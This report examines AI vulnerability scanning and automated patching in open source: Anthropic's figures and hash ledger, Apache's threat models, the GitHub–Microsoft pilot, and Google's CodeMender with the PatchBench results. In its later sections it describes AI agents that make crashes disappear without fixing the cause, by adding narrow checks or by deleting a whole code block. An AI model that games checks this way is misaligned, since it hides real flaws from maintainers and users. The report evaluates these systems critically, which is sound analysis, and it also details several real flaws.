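A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. The firms have reviewed about one in six candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports went out after review. Some confirmed findings were duplicates, and Anthropic may have sent others directly, but it also says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

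"Acknowledged" only means that a maintainer replied, and the reply may have been a rejection. The share of reports with a reply fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Some of the November reports were only days old, so part of the fall may be temporary. Maintainers may also be struggling to keep up with three times as many reports.

### What the 94.2% means

Anthropic calls the 94.2% a true positive rate and counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix as valid. A maintainer may decline to fix a real bug because it falls outside the project's threat model or affects code that attackers can't normally reach. The firms assess each report before the maintainer sees it, so Anthropic can't yet know which bugs the maintainer will decline to fix.

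That is a sensible way to measure whether Claude can recognise a flaw, but a weaker guide to how much of a maintainer's time the reports will waste. In the small test of OSS Scanner, 11 of 97 findings were duplicates. If the same share of the 6,376 reviewed findings were duplicates, the rate excluding them would be about 83%.

Anthropic also hires the firms that make these judgements. The firms have a reason to be accurate, since repeatedly approving bad reports would annoy maintainers and damage their own reputations, but the dashboard doesn't show how often maintainers agreed with them. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, repeats figures for one project that Todd Ouska of wolfSSL gave in Anthropic's launch announcement. Of 74 reports, all but two were valid and five became CVEs. This is good evidence because it comes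 from the people who received the reports, though Anthropic presumably chose a project that was happy with them.

The rate can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed, because the firms started with the ones that looked most serious. In May, the model had rated 27% of all candidates high or critical, but roughly nine in ten of the reviewed candidates had those ratings. The unreviewed candidates would include nearly 30,000 vulnerabilities if 94.2% were real, but about 16,000 if half were. Some of these candidates went directly to maintainers, but Anthropic doesn't publish the maintainers' verdicts.

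The model can find a real flaw but overrate its severity. As of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

The November dashboard shows much closer agreement. Firms gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88% of 1,868 findings, and 96% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical stayed in one of those two categories. The model may have improved, but the two samples also differ. The November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to severe ones, so a finding that a firm has downgraded to low is less likely to appear. Even in this sample, firms lowered 132 of the 302 "critical" ratings.

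### What the model missed

The dashboard doesn't measure missed vulnerabilities, and hearing nothing from Anthropic is little evidence that a project is secure. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects but sent reports to only 281. Some of the others may have had no findings, while others had findings waiting for review. A maintainer outside the programme can't tell which is true of their project, or whether Anthropic scanned it at all.

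Anthropic could estimate its recall from bugs that other people find. Suppose another team independently finds 50 bugs in a project that Anthropic has scanned, and 30 of them are already among Anthropic's candidates. That would suggest a recall of about 60%, though the true figure is probably somewhat lower because both teams are likely to find the easiest bugs. Outsiders can't make this comparison while the candidates are secret.

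In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, found several cases where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. One involved a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long multi-step jobs, that let users of one area delete jobs belonging to another. Garrity also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

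### Why so few patches

The share of reported bugs with a patch rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. In May, Anthropic said the figure was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had fixed bugs without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the workload of maintainers who were already overworked. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Time alone doesn't explain the November figure. Even if all 629 patches were for bugs reported by 22 May, about 60% of the bugs reported by then would still have been unpatched more than five months later, unless many were duplicates. Unannounced fixes may explain more of the gap. Anthropic uses Claude to look for them, but doesn't say how many Claude misses.

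Maintainers also seem to fix the serious bugs first. By May they had patched 75 of an estimated 530 high or critical bugs, or 14%, but only about 2% of the rest. Most direct reports were of less serious bugs, since the model rated only 175 of the first 1,129 high or critical. So a low overall patch rate is less alarming than it looks, although 86% of the serious bugs were still unpatched.

Companies fix vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects do. Claude Security's business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. Anthropic did not publish how many vulnerabilities those customers had found, so their patch rate can't be compared with that of open-source projects.

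Funding can help maintainers, depending on what it pays for. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. Like OpenAI's subsidy, the credits don't pay for maintainers' time. A separate $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others is meant to help maintainers triage the reports they receive and fix the bugs. The Atlantic Council calls such commitments "a genuine start".

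### How the hash ledger works

Anthropic can't safely publish the details of an unpatched flaw. But if it published nothing, outsiders would have to trust its later account of what it had found and when. Its public ledger therefore uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing one character gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find a second text that gives the same string.

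Suppose Claude finds a flaw in an image library. Anthropic writes down the details in a fixed format, including the project, the affected commit, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity. It runs this document through SHA-3-512, a standard hash function, and publishes only the resulting string and a date in a ledger. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger also shows the severity ratings. The project's name stays hidden until the disclosure window closes, when Anthropic publishes the document. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the string in the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the document since it published the string.

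A match doesn't prove that the finding is correct, because a mistaken report has a hash too. It also doesn't prove the date. Anthropic takes the date from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. An outsider who saved a copy of the ledger has better evidence of when the hash first appeared.

A dishonest company could also commit to a thousand guesses and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by never removing a hash and by marking entries that it withdraws. Readers can't use the ledger to check the count of 37,966 candidates, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

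The hashes don't make Anthropic publish on time either. In June, Garrity complained that the ledger had revealed only 27 fixed findings and hadn't changed since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Ten undisclosed findings were already past the 90-day deadline, and a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised was missing. By November the dashboard listed that flaw and many more findings. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged on 16 November that some high and critical findings were still unpublished after their deadline. Anthropic gave those maintainers another 30 days. The extension is probably kinder to the projects than sudden publication, but users have kept running the software without knowing about the flaws.

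### OSS Scanner and the end of human review

Between 22 May and 2 November, the list of candidates grew by about 91 a day, while the firms reviewed about 27 a day. The November count also includes candidates from other Claude models, which may explain some of the growth, but the backlog was clearly getting longer. Anthropic responded on 8 October with OSS Scanner, an opt-in service in which other agents, rather than people, check the model's findings before the service sends them to maintainers.

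Anthropic could presumably afford more reviewers. At 15 minutes per candidate, the pace in Forescout's study of networking software, one person could check all 31,590 in under five years of full-time work. The work would actually take longer because the firms also write reports. But faster review would just lengthen the queue of findings waiting to be patched, since maintainers have patched only an eighth of what they've already received. Skipping review is easier to justify when a project has asked for the findings, because its maintainers know the code and can often check a working demonstration faster than an outside firm could.

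Anthropic accepts established projects whose security matters to many people, using criteria similar to those of Google's OSS-Fuzz. It considers how exposed the code is to remote attacks and how many other projects depend on it. It usually turns down new projects and copies of existing ones. A core maintainer applies through a pull request with the repository's address, a contact and a file of instructions for building the software. The scan runs without internet access. By 10 October the list had nine projects, including Bitcoin Core, Homebrew and the encryption libraries Botan and NSS.

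Each report explains the suspected flaw and includes a reproducer. Where possible, it also names the commit that introduced the flaw and suggests a patch. Pogorelec says maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. This should help with two weaknesses Anthropic admits: exaggerated severity and misunderstood threat models.

Maintainers who have commented publicly are mostly positive. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said that Anthropic's, including the raw ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". In his view, a report with a working exploit gives engineers nearly everything they need, because they can verify it right away. curl's maintainers have also found serious bugs this way. Both projects are well organised and have experienced security staff,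 though, and a small project might find the same reports much harder to handle.

Duplicates are a more specific concern. According to KIberblick, Anthropic said in October that maintainers had received nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November dashboard lists only 3,225. Anthropic explains that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had also stopped counting some it had withdrawn. If the two figures measure the same thing, roughly a third of the unreviewed reports have dropped out of the count. A maintainer may have had to work out that two reports described the same bug, which a human reviewer could have done for them. Duplicates count as valid in the 94.2% figure, so it would not reveal this problem even if it covered these reports.

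KIberblick objects that the scanner mainly helps the projects that need it least, since Anthropic aims it at teams that already keep up with serious reports. A library that two people maintain in their evenings still has to wait for human review. That is true, but sending those maintainers many unchecked reports would probably make things worse. Anthropic could help them by using the reviewers' time it saves on larger projects to check findings for smaller ones, but it hasn't promised to do so.

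The terms leave maintainers with most of the risk. They must check every report and patch before acting on it and keep the reports confidential until they have fixed the flaw, while Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. That cap is unsurprising for a free service, and open-source licences disclaim liability in much the same way. But Anthropic warns in the terms that a suggested patch may break the software, so a maintainer who is short of time can't safely merge it unread.

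Reports from OSS Scanner also have no publication deadline unless Anthropic later validates them. In January 2027, Anthropic will cut the deadline for reviewed findings from 90 days to 30 for high and critical bugs and 45 for the rest, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the new deadlines exclude findings that no person has reviewed. It would be unfair to make maintainers race to fix bugs that may not exist, but attackers can rediscover an unreviewed flaw just as easily as a reviewed one, and if the report gets lost in a busy inbox, no deadline will bring it back to anyone's attention.

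## Human filtering at Apache and in the GitHub–Microsoft pilot

Maintainers who join Anthropic's OSS Scanner check the agent's raw findings themselves. Two other programmes from 2026 put people between the agent and the maintainer. At the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, people did most of their work before the scan, writing down what counts as a vulnerability in each project. In a pilot by GitHub and its parent company Microsoft, researchers checked the findings after the scan and discarded nearly all of them.

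### Apache's threat models

The Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 of its repositories over three days in August 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Alpha-Omega had already run similar scans on two Apache projects, and the results were specific enough to be useful. Outsiders were also sending projects more and more AI-generated reports, many of them unhelpful. Because such reports were coming anyway, Apache decided to run the scans itself and let the projects set the terms.

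Apache's security team first invited projects to work through a threat model. Seventy-five project committees, with more than 180 repositories between them, signed up. Each committee stated what it trusts, what is out of scope and what it leaves to whoever operates the software. The team used a tool from Alpha-Omega to help draft the models from a template, then checked that each one was correct and matched the code as written.

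For example, a data-processing system might let administrators upload jobs containing any code. If this is stated in the threat model, the agent can ignore it and check instead whether an ordinary user can upload a job too.

Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scanning without one, because the agent spent less effort rediscovering decisions that the project had already documented. Apache didn't explain how it made the comparison. If it compared different repositories, the projects that signed up may have had clearer documentation than the rest. The saving also mattered less because Anthropic had donated the scanning. Maintainers probably gained more from not having to reject reports about intended behaviour, but Apache hasn't published an estimate of how much time this saved.

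Apache has run a second system, its own pipeline, since early 2026, and its experience supports the idea. A cheap model filters the code, a mid-sized one makes an inventory and a powerful one does the analysis. Information about a project's architecture, coding standards and deployment "drastically reduced false positives" there too.

The security team's review won't catch every mistake in a threat model, because it is easier to check the model against the code than against how thousands of people run the software. If a committee writes that only trusted colleagues can reach a network port, but many users expose that port to the internet, the agent may dismiss serious flaws in every scan. Apache could check for this by scanning a few repositories without their threat models and having someone read the extra findings.

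Apache reports "low levels of false positives" but gives no figure. It was still sending findings to projects at the time, so most committees could not yet have judged them. It also doesn't describe anyone confirming each finding before a committee receives it. The committee assesses the finding, decides what it means for the code and fixes it on its own timeline, so a high false-positive rate would mean extra work for its members. Apache plans further reviews to remove findings that the threat models should have ruled out, so some of these evidently got through. It is collecting feedback from the committees, and the share of findings they accept would be a much better measure of accuracy than the present description.

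### Reports in order of real risk

Apache orders its reports by what a maintainer should deal with soonest, given how people deploy the software. The foundation writes that a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches "is not the first thing a volunteer should spend a Saturday on". For example, Apache's method would probably put a medium flaw in a login page that every installation exposes above a critical one in a converter for an old file format that almost nobody turns on. Sorting by severity would reverse that order.

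This ordering also makes exaggerated severity ratings less harmful, since volunteers no longer choose what to read first by the rating alone. But open-source projects often know little about their users, who can download the software without telling anyone. The few people who still need the old converter may also wait a long time for a fix.

Apache's next step is to make rescans incremental. Each scan would build on earlier results and track fixes, published CVEs and changes to the threat model. This should stop the agent from reporting the same flaw every month. Tracking the threat model matters because a changed assumption can turn a finding that the project rightly dismissed into a real vulnerability.

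The saving could reduce recall, because an incremental scan that skips unchanged code would not find flaws the first scan missed there. An occasional full scan, preferably with a different model, would find some of them.

### The MDASH pilot

The GitHub–Microsoft pilot used Microsoft's scanner, Codename MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits it to a team that includes several winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. More than 100 specialised agents look for bugs, debate whether they are real and try to prove that an attacker could exploit them. In a test on a driver Microsoft had never released, MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* pointed out that Microsoft had not published the scanner's false-positive rate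 or the number of candidate bugs behind the 16 CVEs it announced.

The pilot shows more clearly how much people have to discard. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that GitHub and Microsoft reduced "thousands" of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, GitHub and Microsoft discarded at least 95% of the findings, and if it means 10,000, they discarded 99%. These percentages are not false-positive rates, because the discarded findings included duplicates.

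商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the GitHub–Microsoft pilot filtered its findings. A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber did the first scan, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out fixes. They spent an average of about two days on each of the six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

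By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%), compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November. Human checking may explain part of the difference, but the six projects also received only about 16 reports each on average, and all six came from a list of projects that GitHub funds. The share fixed may still rise, since Zorz reports that projects fix 95% of what GitHub Security Lab sends them.

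The FORGE Lab also used MDASH on the Linux kernel, with a similar result. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Zhang (2026) counts 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs from the 59 reports. The researchers also built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Of the pilot's 55 fixes, 14 had reached a release, so the other 41 did not yet protect people who install only released versions. Some delay is normal because projects group changes into releases, but it can be dangerous in open source. Once a maintainer merges a fix into a public repository, an attacker can read it, work out the flaw and exploit it on systems still running the old version.

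### Scrutineer: from finding to advisory

Scrutineer, a free tool built for Alpha-Omega, helps security teams follow a finding through to a release. A user enters a repository's address, and the tool drafts a threat model that separates what the project has documented from what the AI model has inferred. It then lists every place where the code does something risky, such as running a command, and checks whether hostile input can reach each one. Keeping the list in the report is meant to make repeated scans check the same places.

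Each finding passes through verification, triage, a draft disclosure and the report itself, and a person must approve each step. For findings rated high or critical, a lightweight automated check sorts them as real, false, already fixed or uncertain. Those classed as real get a second, independent check. Scrutineer identifies whom to contact, and the report goes to the maintainers privately with a proposed patch. Another check looks for changes in the patch that could break programs that depend on the project.

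After a maintainer merges a fix, Scrutineer keeps checking the project's releases until one contains it. It can also export the details as an advisory, a public notice of which versions are affected. Similar tracking in the MDASH pilot would have kept a record of the 41 unreleased fixes.

Scrutineer also accepts findings from other scanners and merges any that duplicate ones it already has. A project's security team could therefore use it to sort reports from outsiders, but a person would still have to make the decisions.

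### What GitHub Security Lab discarded

GitHub Security Lab's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* gives a more detailed account of the findings the lab discarded. It covers runs of the lab's Taskflow Agent, an open framework that divides an audit into small tasks, on about 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users.

| Stage | Issues left |
|---|---|
| The model suggests possible issues | 1,003 |
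| The model reads the code and keeps those it considers exploitable | 139 |
| The lab merges duplicates from repeated runs | 91 |
| Researchers remove 20 false positives | 71 |
| Researchers remove 52 low-severity issues | 19 |

The lab kept about 2% of the original suggestions, but that figure makes the agent look worse than it is, because the model is instructed at the first stage only to list kinds of flaws a component might have, not to check them yet. The researchers' own rejection rate is more informative. They rejected 72 of the 91 issues they examined, or 79%.

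The agent's precision was 78% when counting every real issue, but 21% when counting only those worth reporting. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure while its customers spent most of their time on findings that hardly matter.

The lab considered none of the 20 false positives a hallucination. The researchers could follow the evidence and find the code, but something else prevented the attack, such as a protection built into web browsers. In other cases the model had overlooked one of several login checks. A maintainer can't dismiss such a report at a glance, because everything it cites exists.

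Real findings can also take effort to confirm. In the chat program Rocket.Chat, the agent reported that people could log in with any password. The function that compared passwords returned a "promise", a placeholder for a result that isn't ready yet. The login code didn't wait for the result, and JavaScript treats a placeholder as true, so every password passed. To confirm the flaw, the researchers had to set up a particular version of Rocket.Chat with several connected services and write a program to attack it.

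The lab later added an automatic filter for low-severity issues. It removed about half of them, but it also marked as low severity a couple of borderline vulnerabilities that the lab had reported. On the 91 issues above, such a filter would spare the researchers about 28 checks and lose perhaps 2 of the 19 reports. The lab preferred a filter that lets more issues through. That is sensible while it has researchers to check them, but a volunteer with one free evening a week might reasonably choose the stricter version.

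The lab's figures don't show how many real flaws the model rejected among the other 864 suggestions. Low-severity flaws also aren't always harmless, because attackers sometimes combine several into a serious attack. Projects might welcome a short list of such flaws, reported as ordinary bugs rather than urgent security issues.

The agent's results also depend on the instructions people write for it. The lab suspected that its general tasks were poor at finding memory errors. For Android apps, the lab wrote targeted tasks, which led to the discoveries reported in *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026).

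### The cost of a useful report

The MDASH figures allow a rough estimate of how much time human checking takes. It isn't clear whether "two days per project" means one researcher's time or the whole team's, so the table covers both, assuming eight-hour days.

| | One researcher for two days per project | All seven for two days per project |
|---|---|---|
| Total checking time | 96 hours | 672 hours |
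| Time per report sent | about 1 hour | about 7 hours |
| Time per flaw fixed by 15 November | under 2 hours | about 12 hours |

The lower estimate is plausible only if software removed most of the findings first. With at least 2,000 raw findings, a lone researcher would otherwise have had less than three minutes for each. Neither estimate includes the cost of running the models or the time GitHub Security Lab spent on duplicates.

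The Taskflow Agent's figures suggest a similar amount of review time. The lab's researchers examined nearly five issues for each one they reported. At 15 minutes per issue, as in Forescout's study, that comes to about 70 minutes per report. If each issue took an hour, which seems more likely when someone has to install the application first, it would be nearly five hours.

Human filtering may be worthwhile even at the higher MDASH estimate of 672 hours of checking. An ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organisers that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, maintainers would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours for 2,000 raw findings, but only 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports. Filtering would therefore save at least 278 hours overall, after subtracting the time spent checking. The saving would be smaller if maintainers could recognise duplicates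 quickly. But the researchers were paid for their hours, while many maintainers would have read the reports in their free time.

Maintainers disagree about how much of the problem this solves. According to 商傳媒, a Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends entirely on maintainers' limited time. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes nearly the opposite at curl, where assessing a report takes hours to days and the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem. Filtering would save more time for a project like curl, while a project like Netty would benefit more from the proposed fixes, if maintainers can merge them without much rewriting.

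### Projects without a foundation or sponsor

All these programmes chose which projects to help. Apache scanned its own repositories, and the pilot's six projects came from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund. According to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*, the fund pays maintainers to take part in a three-week security programme. Starting with widely used software makes sense, but a small library can be part of many larger programs without attracting a sponsor.

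*Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) shows what can happen when a project has to filter reports itself. Security reports for QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, used to go through one volunteer. By June the volume had become unsustainable, so the project moved reports to a confidential tracker where more people could help. One person filed 120 plausible issues within minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and the project still needed a specialist to judge whether the problem was serious.

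Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that less popular projects used to get about one report a month, but some projects now get hundreds at once. QEMU has several volunteers, but someone who maintains a library alone would need 100 to 200 hours to read 200 reports at ImageMagick's pace.

A shared service could do this checking for small projects. The Taskflow Agent left about 2.3 issues per repository for people to examine. If each issue took an hour, checking 10,000 repositories would take 23,000 hours, or roughly 13 people working full-time for a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the work would cost $2.3 million, less than a fifth of the $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic and others have provided. At the pilot's two to fourteen person-days per project, it would take about 90 to 640 people a year. Small libraries contain less code than ImageMagick, so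 the lower figures are more realistic for them. The work would also have to continue as the code changed.

Sharing the work among volunteers is harder to sustain. The team that assigns CVEs for JavaScript projects supported by the OpenJS Foundation stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, and Express, one of the six projects in the pilot, took the same break. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching in the JavaScript world. The team published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total so far, despite stopping mid-month. No emergency came up during the break, but a service that small projects relied on all year would need paid staff to cover such absences.

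A small project could adopt some of Apache's method with little effort. Its maintainer could review a machine-drafted threat model, correct the wrong assumptions and keep it in the repository, where outside scanners could use it too. That should leave fewer mistaken reports to filter. For valid reports, a shared service could supply a tested patch, but someone with authority over the project would still have to merge it and publish a release. Paying for more filtering won't get the fix to users if the only maintainer has stopped answering email.

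## Google's automated patches for open-source bugs

Since July 2026, Google has attached AI-written patches to some of the bug reports it sends to open-source projects. The patches address the shortage of people to write fixes, which left most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported unfixed. But maintainers still have to decide whether each patch is correct, and a patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong.

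### From fuzzing to fixing

The patches come through OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016. Each project needs fuzz targets (also called harnesses), small programs that feed generated inputs into one part of its code. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) credit OSS-Fuzz with tens of thousands of bugs and a near-zero false positive rate. That rate is believable for a fuzzer, but the service can't find bugs in code that no fuzz target reaches.

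Google first used AI to widen that reach. In 2023 it showed that language models could write and improve fuzz targets, which led to the discovery of new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. By November 2024, Google had a model that could draft a target, test it, correct it and sort the resulting crashes (Google, 2024).

Big Sleep, an agent from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero research team, looks for vulnerabilities itself. Its first real find, covered by ITPro, was an exploitable memory error in the database engine SQLite. In 2025 it found another SQLite flaw, which Google believed only attackers knew about, according to The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names FFmpeg and ImageMagick among the projects where the agent found flaws. As with Sashiko's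 CVE count, these finds don't show how many bugs the agent missed.

Google also uses AI on its own code. The Chrome 149 and 150 releases contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined according to SecurityWeek, and few volunteer projects could keep up with that many.

In January 2024, Google reported that an early automated repair system had resolved 15% of the bugs it tried to fix. A later academic agent, described in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz*, produced plausible patches for 61% to 72% of past OSS-Fuzz bugs. In this field, a patch is "plausible" if it passes the available checks. Google announced its own repair agent, CodeMender, in October 2025 and connected it to OSS-Fuzz nine months later.

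### How CodeMender makes and checks a patch

When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error, it passes the crash details and the source code to CodeMender. The agent first looks for the root cause, following several hypotheses in parallel, and can use a debugger and a code search tool. In an example from *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), the crash report showed a write past the end of a memory buffer, but the actual mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements while parsing them.

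CodeMender then edits the code and runs a series of checks on the patch. If the patch fails one, the agent can revise it and try again.

| Check | What a pass shows | How a wrong patch can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the program | The code compiles | Most wrong patches compile |
| Rerun the crashing input | That input no longer causes a crash | Other inputs still trigger the same flaw |
| Run the project's tests | The tested features still work | The patch changes something that no test covers |
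| Have a second model compare the old and new code | The model sees no unwanted change | It shares a wrong assumption with the model that wrote the patch |
| Human review at Google | An engineer finds the fix convincing | The engineer doesn't know what the project's users rely on |

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a patch can hide a symptom. mruby compiles a program and then runs the result on a virtual machine. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array. In one situation it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments separate. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

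mruby's developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, describe an AI agent that instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash had occurred, to make sure that the first argument was an array. The original input stopped crashing, but similar code could still cause the same bad read through another routine. If the first argument happened to be an array, the program took it for the whole list and silently produced a wrong result. A fuzzer is unlikely to report that, because nothing crashes. The patch therefore made part of the bug harder to find than it had been before.

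Other patches remove the flaw but also change what the program does. When an agent had to fix a memory error in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, it stopped the crash by deleting the entire block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Testing a patch on more inputs helps, but can't prove that the patch is correct. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch may pass every such test while an attacker can still reach the defect by another route. Expert review is usually reliable, but it takes the time that automated patches are supposed to save.

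### Acceptance and conditions

In the six months to October 2025, open-source projects accepted 72 CodeMender fixes, including some in projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. Google didn't say how many it had submitted, only that projects had accepted "many". Nine months later, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) still included no count other than the 72, and Kilian and Ingram gave neither a new count nor an acceptance rate. In OpenAI's comparable programme, maintainers had accepted 54% of the patches by early October 2026.

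An acceptance rate would not show how many patches were correct, since maintainers can merge a bad patch or leave a good one unmerged. The rate would be more useful if Google also published how many accepted patches the projects later had to fix or revert.

The automated patches cover only memory-safety bugs in C and C++ code. Projects in those languages that use OSS-Fuzz receive the patches with their bug reports by default, and can opt out in their configuration. Google also checks each project's contribution rules and withholds patches if the project restricts AI-written code. The default seems reasonable, because these projects signed up for the bug reports and can ignore the patches. But the maintainers of a small project with no AI policy may not realise they can opt out.

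Google's engineers currently review every patch before it is sent, but Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the beta phase. If the reviews end, maintainers will be the first people to read the patches, as they already are with reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. The number of bugs to fix is also likely to grow. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, though a higher score for finding flaws doesn't mean that a model writes better fixes.

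### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge final in August 2025 was an early controlled test of systems that both find and patch software flaws. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. Most of the flaws were newly written so that the models couldn't have seen the fixes in training.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. A project that ran only one of the systems would have found and patched fewer flaws.

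The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and provided 11 patches for them. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches were for Java code and none fixed the six real flaws in C. That is a poor sign for a service that covers only C and C++, though six flaws is a tiny sample and models have improved since. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

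The scoring penalized wrong answers only lightly. A system lost about 6% of its score on a challenge if half of its submissions were wrong. Theori came third even though only 32% of its patches were accurate. Its accuracy was low largely because it sent bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Maintainers who received those bursts would probably have stopped reading its patches. The top two teams, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, had accuracy rates of 84% and 79%.

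Zhang and colleagues then tested two simpler agents, Claude Code and a component of Team Atlanta's system, on the same 63 flaws. They gave the agents the inputs that triggered each flaw. Each patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests. Google lists the same automatic checks for OSS-Fuzz. Two experts then judged the patches that passed.

Claude Code passed the automatic checks on 53 flaws, but the experts rejected its fixes for 20 of them (38%). The other agent passed the checks on 57, and the experts rejected its fixes for 26 (46%). Some patches cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing the cause. In an image library, one patch stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. Another introduced a memory leak by removing a call that released memory.

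The expert review took about one working week per agent, or around 45 minutes per flaw. An ImageMagick maintainer gave a similar figure for reading and understanding a security report. A project that checked AI patches this carefully would save the time needed to write a fix but little of the time needed to understand the problem.

### Patches that stop the crash and are still wrong

The agents in that test used models from around early 2025. Shen and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and found a similar problem. Their benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. On an older benchmark, they had found that a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which suggests that the models partly remembered them. So for PatchBench, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code.

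Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash report. The older benchmark accepted any patch that stopped the original crash. Shen and colleagues used fuzzing to generate more inputs that triggered the same flaw, typically a few dozen, as well as harmless inputs. A patch had to stop every crash, pass the project's tests and, on the harmless inputs, produce the same output as a version the researchers had fixed by hand.

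| Agent | Stops the original crash | Passes all checks | Crash-stopping patches that fail another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta's system) | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% | 45% |

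Even with the best agent, two in five patches that stopped the crash were wrong. About half of the wrong patches added a narrow check near the crash, as in mruby. When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the best agent's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

These figures probably overstate how often patches for ordinary bugs are wrong. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, which was true of only 92 of the 300 tasks in the older benchmark. They also didn't test CodeMender, whose commercial version uses Gemini 3.5 Flash by default but adds analysis tools that the agent in the table may not have had.

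Of the 144 Codex patches that passed every other check, 18 (one in eight) failed the comparison of outputs. The researchers read all 18 and found that none had properly fixed the flaw. A pipeline that tried many crashing inputs and ran the project's tests, but did not compare outputs, would have let these patches through.

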